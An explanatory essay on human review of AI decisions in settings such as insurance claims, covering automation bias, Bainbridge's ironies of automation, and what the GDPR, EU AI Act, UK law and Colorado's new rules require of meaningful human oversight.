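# Human review of AI decisions at work, and the unrecorded work people do

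## What it means to have a person check an AI's decisions

Many organisations let an AI system propose decisions about people, such as whether to pay an insurance claim or grant a loan, and have an employee check its proposals. This is usually called "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve, change or reject the AI's output before it takes effect. But people use the phrase loosely, and what the person contributes depends on details it leaves out.

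Suppose an insurance office receives 1,000 claims a day. An AI reads each claim, compares it with the policy and proposes to pay it, pay part of it or refuse it. Five reviewers share the proposals, and claimants hear nothing until a reviewer has approved or changed the decision. Each reviewer therefore has 200 claims a day, which leaves two minutes and 24 seconds per claim in an eight-hour day without a break.

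The office is invented, but real ones are similar. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system that the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in power cuts. Seven AI agents (programs that each carry out part of a task on their own) check the cover, the weather, signs of fraud and so on. The last agent summarizes the others' decisions for an employee, who decides on the payment. A claim reaches that employee less than five minutes after the customer files it.

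### Four jobs for a person

Our invented office could use people in four quite different ways.

| Job | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Approves, changes or rejects every proposal | The claim waits |
| Watcher | Follows decisions as they go out and can stop or change one | The AI's decision takes effect |
| Appeals handler | Reopens a decision when a claimant objects | The decision stands |
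| Rule-setter | Sets limits in advance, such as the largest sum the AI may pay alone | The AI carries on under the existing limits |

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a person who approves decisions a "gate", because no decision takes effect without their approval, and a person who watches decisions a "switch", because decisions take effect unless they intervene. An older, widely used scale of automation places these roles at adjacent levels. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this small step gives the person a different kind of role.

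The approver is commonly said to be "in the loop", the watcher "on the loop", and the person who sets the rules "over the loop" or "in command". An expert group's 2019 guidelines for the European Commission list all three as ways to achieve oversight. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision gives the strongest control but is slow, and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Watching takes less effort but relies on vigilance, which fades, and someone who looks only at totals learns late about harm to individuals. The same work recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with individual approval only for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

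Appeals don't fit this vocabulary well. An appeals handler can correct a single decision, but sees only the decisions that claimants contest. Claimants don't appeal when they are paid too much, and some people who are wrongly refused will give up.

Companies don't distinguish between the terms either. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* promises "human-in-the-loop oversight" and explains it as designated people who monitor the AI and can intervene, which describes a watcher. In 2025, software handled 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims from start to finish and sent uncertain cases to staff. In the Australian food claims, a person makes every payment decision. A customer can't tell from the phrase "human in the loop" whether anyone looked at the claim.

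### Being there, and being able to change the result

Suppose the reviewers' screen has two buttons, "release" and "hold". A reviewer can stop a payment but can't alter the sum or turn a refusal into a payment. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats the AI and the person as one computation that at certain points puts a question to the person. A question is real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and stopping the process does not count as an output. If none of the questions is real, as here, the paper calls the arrangement "trivial monitoring". The name is a little harsh, since the power to stop a bad payment may be worth a lot, and the paper acknowledges that it can matter for safety. But a reviewer who can only hold back the refusal letter can't help a claimant whom the AI has wrongly refused.

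If the reviewer can change the amount, the arrangement is what Chiodo and colleagues call "endpoint action", in which the AI does its part and the person finishes the job. If the reviewer can also send the AI back to reread an invoice, add a fact and look at the new proposal, as many times as needed, the arrangement is "involved interaction". They prefer this form because it gives the person more chances to notice a problem before the decision is final, although it makes the outcome harder to predict and explain.

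Giving people a way to override an AI's decisions is not enough. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it. But according to *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that to intervene, a person needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. They warn that without the control, the person bears responsibility for harm they cannot prevent.

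Meaningful review is review by someone with the authority, time, information and competence to change the outcome. (The law has its own definitions.) In the claims office, this means a reviewer who can refuse or pay a claim without asking a manager, has more than two minutes for a difficult file, sees the claimant's documents as well as the AI's summary of them, and knows how to assess a claim. The summary deserves some suspicion, because a reviewer who reads nothing else gets all their information about the claim from the system under review. The EDPS briefing, following earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, adds that the reviewer must be trying to catch mistakes. A bonus for speed can remove that motive even when the other conditions are met.

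### Overrides, rubber stamps and automation bias

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from what the AI proposed. Overrides are easy to count, but the count alone doesn't show whether review reduced errors, because even a low rate of wrong overrides can cancel the benefit of the corrections when most proposals are already correct. Suppose the AI gets 50 of the day's 1,000 claims wrong. The reviewers correct 30 of these, a correction rate of 60%, but they also wrongly change 19 of the 950 correct proposals, a wrong-override rate of 2%. The log then holds 49 overrides. The office sends out 39 wrong decisions (20 the reviewers missed and 19 they introduced), compared with 50 without review. If the wrong-override rate were 4%, the reviewers would introduce 38 errors, and the office would send out 58 wrong decisions, more than if it had no reviewers.

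A more demanding standard, which researchers call synergy, is that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. To test for synergy, the office would also have to know how its reviewers decide the same claims without the AI.

Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them, and it can come from fatigue rather than laziness. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents stop paying close attention to what they permit after enough requests for permission. A reviewer on the 180th claim of the day is in much the same position. Baum and Laux hold that someone who must click "approve" on every case but exercises no judgement is part of the process but does not oversee it.

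Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. It overlaps with rubber-stamping, but a reviewer can read the file and still defer to the machine. In *Automation*, a report for NASA on some of the early experiments, Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a reviewer overlooks a duplicate invoice that the AI also overlooked. In a commission error, they follow the aid despite contrary evidence or without checking, as when a reviewer refuses a claim as late although a letter in the file proves it was on time.

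In one of Skitka's studies, 80 students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students with only the instruments. The aid gave wrong instructions for six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Over all 100 events, though, the group with the aid did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68.

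These were students doing a simple task, so we can't assume the exact figures hold for insurance staff. The pattern is still instructive, because the aid improved the students' overall results but made them do worse when it failed. Excessive trust in the aid doesn't seem to fully explain this, since the students estimated its reliability at about 82%, below the actual 94%, and still followed its wrong instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites evidence of automation bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, and notes that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

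### Bainbridge's ironies

Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of a human in the loop to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack; and to machine learning, where people supply the labels and corrections that a system learns from. Doubts about whether the person can do the job come mainly from aviation and process control, the running of plants such as refineries and power stations.

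The classic paper on this subject is the five-page *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She used "irony" for circumstances that produce the direct opposite of what one would expect. Her paper was timely. Strauch, in a 2017 tribute with the same title, recalls the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and a run of aircraft accidents in the same decade. Investigators blamed operator errors, among other things, for the Three Mile Island accident, and managers, designers and regulators then called for systems without operators. Bainbridge explained why automation would not get rid of operator error.

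Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because they suit a person or belong together, and designers may give little thought to helping the operator with them. The operator's two remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

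People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from the 1940s and 1950s in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The deeper problem is that the company may have installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator. The operator then has no way to check its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable, which is why Bainbridge called monitoring the computer "an impossible task".

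A person who takes over from an automated system needs skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After long enough spent only monitoring, the experienced operator works like a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing right now. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to step in suddenly can't do that. Yet a takeover usually means that something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than normal.

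Bainbridge also saw that the damage could stay hidden for a generation. The first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand and still relied on that experience, which their successors would not have. Later writers use the term "deskilling" for this loss of ability after a machine takes over a task. Her remedies included a period of hands-on control in every shift and practice on simulators, though simulators cannot reproduce faults that no one has foreseen. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since they give people the least practice.

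Not all of Bainbridge's argument applies to a claims office. A claim can wait until tomorrow, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they have time. A reviewer who gets a new file every two minutes is busier than an operator watching a dial that doesn't move, though if 50 in 1,000 proposals are bad, the reviewer is also looking for something rare. The "impossible task" also depends on why the company bought the AI. If it judges claims better than the staff do, Bainbridge's difficulty applies in full. If it is only cheaper, a competent reviewer with enough time may well judge a particular claim better than it does. Her point about practice applies most directly, because a reviewer who only sees claims with an answer attached gets little practice at working one out. Mitchell and colleagues think that today's AI agents make this worse, and that overseeing them wears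 down the abilities it requires.

### The phone call

Bainbridge also observed that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so an employer that trains operators to follow instructions still relies on them to "fill in the gaps". *The ironies of human factors* (2025), on the website of the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, goes further and treats procedures and automation as dependent on the variability of what people do, which engineers tend to regard as a liability.

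Suppose a clerk in the claims office is handling a form about a burst pipe, before the office starts using AI. Every box is complete and the sum is small, but the claimant lives in a ground-floor flat and has listed only a ruined hall carpet. The clerk finds this odd and phones the claimant. The water reached three rooms, but the claimant, who is elderly, thought the form allowed only one. No procedure required the call, and the office's figures show only a claim that took longer than it should have.

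This is unrecorded work, which keeps an organisation running but appears in no job description, procedure or performance measure. When the AI takes over, it proposes to pay for the carpet. The proposal matches the form and the policy, so a reviewer approves it, and an audit that compares decisions with files would mark it correct. The correction rate does not change, even though the payment leaves out two of the claimant's rooms.

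People who study arrangements like this one disagree about what the person is for. Some defend human review as a safeguard, because a person with real authority can catch errors and answer for the decision. Critics say that review is mostly for show, because reviewers approve what they see, and that their presence makes the system look safer than it is. Others would give the checking to software, which can examine all 1,000 claims without tiring. A fourth group holds that people contribute most through unrecorded work, such as the clerk's phone call, and that an organisation can lose this work without noticing when it automates the job.

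## The case for human review as a safeguard, and what the law requires

People can accept that the AI makes fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers and still defend human review. Some cases depend on a fact that nobody gave the system, and someone who loses a job or a claim may deserve a hearing, an explanation and a person who is accountable for the result.

### The broken leg

The best-known argument about missing facts comes from Paul Meehl, a psychologist who favoured formulas. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules. The rules did at least as well in nearly all of them. In a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he described an exception. A sociologist has an equation that uses a professor's age, subject and introversion to predict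 whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a probability of 90%. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible sociologist would abandon the equation.

The equation has no term for broken legs because they are rare and none appeared in the sociologist's sample. The sociologist can still take one into account, since anyone knows that a broken leg makes it hard to go to the cinema.

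Claims offices also get broken-leg cases. Suppose a policy requires customers to report a theft within 48 hours, and the AI refuses a claim for a stolen bicycle because it arrived nine days after the theft. The owner writes back that the thief knocked him off the bicycle and he spent the week in hospital, which the claim form gave him no place to mention.

The argument has changed since 1957, when Meehl's equation had three inputs and could not use a doctor's note. A modern language model that reads the hospital's letter can work out what it means for the deadline. Reviewers therefore contribute common sense less often and missing facts more often, so it matters where they get their information. A reviewer who sees only the file that the AI saw, or a summary of it, will find few broken-leg cases that the AI could not have found.

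Meehl also thought that when the formula and our heads disagree, we should follow our heads if the case is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, warned that experts who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, and make more wrong changes than right ones. The broken leg is a good argument for letting reviewers override the AI when they can point to a fact it lacked, but not when they only have a hunch.

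### A hearing, a reason and someone to answer

The bicycle owner can get his refusal reversed only if someone with the power to act on his letter reads it. Defenders of human review value the exchange between claimant and reviewer for its own sake. A claimant can tell a reviewer that the office has misread the rule, or that the rule makes no sense in this case. The reviewer can reply with a reason, which the claimant can then dispute before an ombudsman or a court.

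Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgement on grounds other than catching errors, because they expect that argument to weaken as machines improve. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should also be subject to such decisions. A juror could one day be a defendant, and knowing this affects how the juror judges. A machine has nothing comparable at stake. The argument seems weaker for an insurance claim over spoiled food than for a prison sentence, although a claims clerk could also need to make a claim one day.

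Making a named employee answerable for an AI decision gives them a reason to check it properly before signing, provided they have real authority over it. This is a better argument for human review than the need for someone to blame, because a company can answer for its software as it does for its delivery vans. Blaming an employee who cannot change the decision is also unfair, as Gaube and colleagues warn.

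### Nine roles for a person

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles that a human in the loop can play. They use the phrase for anyone who takes part in a particular decision alongside an algorithm, including people who approve decisions and people who handle appeals. The examples here come from the invented claims office.

| Role | What the person is there for | Example |
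|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, adapt to unusual situations or counter bias | A reviewer pays a claim that the AI refused after misreading an invoice |
| Resilience | To stop the system or keep the work going when it fails | Staff handle claims by hand during an outage |
| Justificatory | To make the decision legitimate by giving reasons | A reviewer explains why the policy excludes slow leaks |
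| Dignitary | To treat the affected person with respect | Someone phones a family whose house has burned down before refusing their claim |
| Accountability | To bear responsibility or liability | A named manager answers to the ombudsman |
| Stand-in | To serve as proof that the organisation took care, or to represent human values | The company tells its regulator that a person sees every claim |
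| Friction | To slow the process down | The system cannot cancel 10,000 policies until someone approves |
| "Warm body" | To preserve a job | A union agreement keeps five reviewers employed |
| Interface | To help people use the system | A clerk takes an elderly claimant through the online form |

Only the corrective role is directly about accuracy, although resilience and friction can limit the damage when the system goes wrong. An experiment showing that reviewers miss most of an AI's errors would weaken the case for the corrective role, but it would have little bearing on whether the family should get a phone call. Evidence about how well reviewers catch errors therefore can't settle the whole case for human review.

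However, these roles still depend partly on accuracy. A reviewer who cannot tell whether a refusal was right can only present the AI's reasons as their own, which is a poor justification. A hearing is not worth much if the person listening cannot recognise a good objection.

Not all nine of these roles are good reasons to employ a reviewer. If a company keeps someone purely as a stand-in, people are reassured but no one reviews the decisions. The roles can also conflict, since a reviewer who is there to slow things down will annoy a manager who wants the queue cleared. Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers often require a person without deciding what the person is for. They want the law to specify the role and ensure that the person can perform it.

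### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

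Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When organisations rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. These are mostly rights to a hearing, and Article 22 does not require the human to be more accurate than the machine.

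The word "solely" matters because an organisation could try to escape the article by having someone click to approve every decision. The EU's data protection authorities, then known collectively as the Article 29 Working Party, ruled this out in guidelines from 2018. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

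In a Dutch case, several drivers sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had examined the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that this human involvement was much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's legal protection, because the lender may not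 know how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

After SCHUFA, whether a credit score counts as an automated decision depends on how much it determined the result, even if a bank employee made the final decision. The ruling leaves room for argument about how much a lender must rely on a score to be drawing on it "strongly", especially when the lender also considers several other factors.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, regulates oversight partly through product design. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces against a watchlist, two people must generally separately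 confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also monitor how the systems operate and keep the logs they generate for at least six months.

Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute, but it only requires the developer to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the focus on developers neglects the design and working conditions that help cause the bias. Skitka's results give some reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since the students knew their aid could fail.

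High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. In insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so it would not normally include a system that decides claims for burst pipes. The main high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### The UK's new articles

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

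The larger change is that organisations no longer need one of the three special grounds to let software make a significant decision alone. Article 22B keeps tight limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other decisions, Article 22C requires safeguards: the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

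The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has issued draft guidance on the new articles. Under its older guidance on AI, reviewers should weigh and interpret an AI recommendation rather than routinely apply it. They should look at all the available input data, take other factors into account and be able to go against the recommendation.

In practice, the UK's approach lets an insurer replace approvers with appeals handlers. That may suit the bicycle owner, who knows his claim failed and has a letter to send, but it doesn't help the claimant with the burst pipe, who received money for a hall carpet and doesn't know there is anything to contest.

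### Colorado's four conditions

Colorado specifies in unusual detail what a reviewer must do. The governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The act applies from 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. It covers decisions about employment, housing, lending, insurance and several other fields.

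Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. As Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* sets out, the reviewer must be a trained person who:

- has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
- considers the relevant primary evidence;
- does not default to the system's output;
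- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it.

An inspector could check most of this from staff records and files. The condition that reviewers not default to the AI's output is harder to check, because it concerns their thinking. A reviewer who agreed with the AI after careful thought may leave the same record as one who agreed without thinking.

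The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* sets out how the review should work. Where feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, and the organisation must protect the reviewer from retaliation. It must also record who the reviewer was, what evidence was available, when the review took place and why the reviewer reached the result. The reply to the person affected must give reasons specific to their evidence instead of repeating the system's general logic.

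One of the draft's examples is a broken-leg case. A property company's system predicts that a tenant is unlikely to pay the rent, partly because of recorded breaches of the rental agreement, and the company decides not to renew the lease. Investigations found the tenant not at fault for some of the breaches, but the records don't include this. Running the system again wouldn't help, because it would still lack that fact, so the reviewer has to look at the tenant's evidence.

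The review is much more limited in the draft's example of a shopper whom a store's system has refused a credit card. The reviewer checks only that the system worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold. This would catch a malfunction, but not a threshold that makes no sense for this shopper.

The difference arises partly because review is required only where it is commercially reasonable. The draft lists factors for judging this, such as the severity of the harm, whether it can be undone, the cost of a review and the size of the organisation. If a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need, the draft presumes that review is reasonable unless the organisation shows otherwise. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules also specify when companies can decline a request for review.

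### If the reviewer saw the score

Colorado's act applies only to technology that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An employer who can show that a tool had no such influence does not owe applicants the act's disclosures or a review, so it matters a lot who has to prove the influence.

In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the test for public comment. Both presumed influence if the decision-maker had seen a score or recommendation about the person and made a decision consistent with it. Under the stricter version, an employer could rebut this presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. The other focused instead on whether the decision-maker had independently examined substantial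 other information, with the authority and understanding to act on it.

The department chose the second version, which the US Chamber of Commerce, the business federation, supported. But in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on the Chamber's behalf to the presumption itself. The presumption automatically applies when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the tool for independent reasons. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, penalises accuracy and removes an incentive to have people review decisions at all.

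The objection has some force. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a good reviewer will almost always agree with it, but so will one who rubber-stamps its decisions. The employer is much better placed than a rejected applicant to find out which kind of reviewer it has. The most direct way to tell would be to have reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the score, and it is a pity that the department did not choose the version that listed this step.

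The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. The presumption no longer seems to depend on agreement. It applies once the employer has reviewed a score, ranking or recommendation before or during the decision. Employers can now use a decision that went against the output as evidence to rebut the presumption. This addresses Crenshaw's complaint about agreement, but not in the way the Chamber hoped, because the presumption now covers more decisions.

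An employer can also rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. Neither version in the August notice mentioned time. In the rules' example, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. An employer whose manager simply picks whoever the tool ranked first, and checks nothing more, cannot rebut it.

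Staney points out that employers bought these tools to get through applicants faster, and says the speed now counts against them. The claims office would likewise struggle to show that two minutes and 24 seconds is enough time to review a disputed fire claim.

A rejected applicant who asks for a human review must get an acknowledgement within 10 days and a result within 45, and AI may not assist in the review. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and organisations get 60 days to fix a violation. The AI company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and a court order has put enforcement of the new act on hold until two weeks after the judge rules.

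The act also has a gap that matters for review, because it excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information. An AI that recommends refusing a claim is covered, but one that only summarises the file may not be, even if the summary leaves out a letter from the hospital.

### Who has to show that review was real

Under the GDPR, the UK's articles and Colorado's act, real human involvement before a decision can exempt it from the special rules for automated decisions. If there was none, the person affected can generally ask for human review afterwards. California's new rules, which also apply from 1 January 2027, have a similar exemption. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only technology that decides without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant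 information and have the authority to change the decision.

Adding a human reviewer exempts fewer decisions in Colorado than in California. A reviewer may meet all three of California's conditions and still give the score a lot of weight, in which case the tool may have materially influenced the decision under Colorado's law. Adding a reviewer doesn't exempt an organisation from the AI Act, because human oversight is one of the conditions for using a high-risk system.

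| Law | Who must show it | What counts as proof |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the data | The reviewer's authority and competence, use of all the relevant data, and how strongly the decision drew on the score |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | The organisation responsible for the data | Meaningful involvement, taking account of the extent of profiling |
| AI Act | The developer for the design, the user organisation for the staffing | Technical documentation, the overseers' competence, training and authority, and the system's logs |
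| Colorado | The organisation that used the tool, once it has reviewed the output | Independent review of other substantial information, with enough time, authority and expertise, or a decision against the output |

In the EU and the UK, the burden follows from a general principle that organisations must be able to show that they comply with data protection law. Colorado imposes it when an employer looks at the score, and lists the evidence that would meet it. This gives employers a clearer idea of what to record. It may also encourage them to override the AI a few times for the record, since an override helps their case whether or not it was correct. The August draft went further and treated a full reversal as a sign that the review had been meaningful.

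### A duty does not create an ability

A law can require people to oversee AI without making them good at it. Ben Green, a critic of these laws, argues that people mostly cannot do what the laws expect of them. If he is right, the laws could do harm by making poor systems look respectable.

Defenders can reply that the duty falls mainly on the organisation rather than the reviewer. Article 26 requires the employer to find a competent reviewer and give that person authority and support. An employer who cannot do so should not use the system for high-risk decisions. Under the GDPR or Colorado's act, an employer whose reviewers have neither the time nor the expertise cannot rely on the claim that a person decided. Poland's job centres, with their overworked and undertrained advisers, would do badly under these tests.

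This is a good reply as far as working conditions go. Requiring pilots to hold a licence doesn't teach anyone to fly, but it keeps out people who can't, because pilots have to pass a test in the air. But none of these laws sets a minimum correction rate for reviewers, or generally requires an organisation to measure one. The claims office could hire qualified staff, give them 20 minutes per claim, document every decision and still catch only 10 of the day's 50 errors.

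For the other roles, the strength of the objection depends on which ability the reviewer lacks. Most competent employees can listen to a claimant, explain a refusal and pass a new document to someone who can act on it, even if they would do badly at spotting the AI's errors unaided. The bicycle owner has already reported the week in hospital, and he needs a reviewer who understands why it matters. Catching an error that nobody has complained about is much harder, and a duty to review does less to make people capable of that than of the other tasks.

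## The case that human review gives only the appearance of control

It's tempting to think that a weak check can't do much harm. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that it can. He collected 41 laws, bills, official guidelines and other documents from around the world about people overseeing algorithms in government. His case against them has three parts:

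1. People cannot reliably do what these policies require.
2. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms acceptable without fixing them.
3. They also move the blame for harm from the people who chose the algorithm to the staff who use it.

The claim about reviewers' ability has the most evidence, from experiments and field studies. The other two rest on a few cases and a lot of inference. Green thinks the claim about blame would hold even if reviewers were good at their job.

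### What the policies require

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the GDPR does. Green objects that an agency can escape such a rule by adding a token reviewer. He also objects that the rule misses the most controversial uses, such as criminal justice, where a person already made the final decision. The first objection is now somewhat weaker in Europe, because courts in the Uber and SCHUFA cases applied the GDPR's rule despite a nominal human decision.

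Another 14 documents stress that staff are free to depart from the algorithm. Green cites evidence that people use this freedom badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges, by contrast, often override the algorithm and detain defendants it recommended releasing. A defender could reply that these judges aren't necessarily mistaken, since they may be weighing something the score leaves out. But Green also cites a finding that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is harder to defend.

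The last seven documents require "meaningful" involvement, which generally means that reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Judges can already disagree with algorithms. Explanations of an algorithm can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Considering all the relevant information is difficult because automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify, and people unknowingly give more weight to whatever the algorithm highlights. In the claims office, a fraud score on every file could make reviewers think more about fraud and less about hardship, even if they believed they were ignoring the score.

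### Unable, or badly placed?

Poor average performance shows that the arrangements researchers studied mostly failed, but other arrangements might still work. Green calls how far better design could help an "open empirical question", and he cites an exception. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of their algorithm's errors. One good result among many bad ones is weak evidence for human review, but it counts against the idea that people can't do it.

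Averages also combine overrides based on a missing fact, like the bicycle owner's week in hospital, with overrides based on a hunch. If hunches are more common, overrides can do harm on average even though those based on facts improve decisions.

Green has a better reason for pessimism. He draws on Bainbridge's "impossible task" and adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one. This seems right when nobody can check the answer at the time. A judge, for example, can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. It's less convincing for a reviewer who can open an invoice and see that the AI misread the total, even if the AI reads invoices more accurately on average.

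### Reassurance

Green uses *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* to show how oversight makes a flawed tool acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider, at sentencing, scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness, so it required warnings to accompany the scores and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

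Green finds this circular. A score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences, so if it must not change any, there is no reason to use it. That overstates the problem a little, because a score could tip a borderline case without deciding it alone. But he is right that the court had little basis for expecting judges to tell good scores from bad ones. He says the court should have examined whether the tool was good enough for judges to use at all.

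Nobody knows what governments would have done without human oversight. Oversight "legitimises" a bad algorithm only if the government would otherwise have improved or abandoned it. Some governments would have, while others might have let it run unsupervised. But Green does show that agencies use oversight to reassure people. All ten of his documents on controversial American risk tools emphasise human discretion. Allegheny County's human services department said, with some justification, that its tool had few, if any, unintended bad effects because staff were willing to use their own judgement.

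The public can't easily tell when human review gives only the appearance of control. Green cites studies in which people considered algorithms' decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, so an organisation has an incentive to make its reviewers visible. This assumes that seeing a reviewer raises trust, which is a plausible inference, but that trust may not match the actual risk. A claims office whose reviewers introduced more errors than they corrected could still truthfully tell every customer that a person had checked their claim.

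Reviewers also have other roles, such as hearing objections, but these don't excuse an office for advertising human review as protection against mistakes without ever measuring whether it prevents them.

Managers can mislead themselves too. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have reason to. People rely on the system more after each uneventful week, and serious failures may be too rare to correct this. The paper proposes this mechanism without measuring it, but it would explain how an organisation could sincerely believe in a check that had stopped working.

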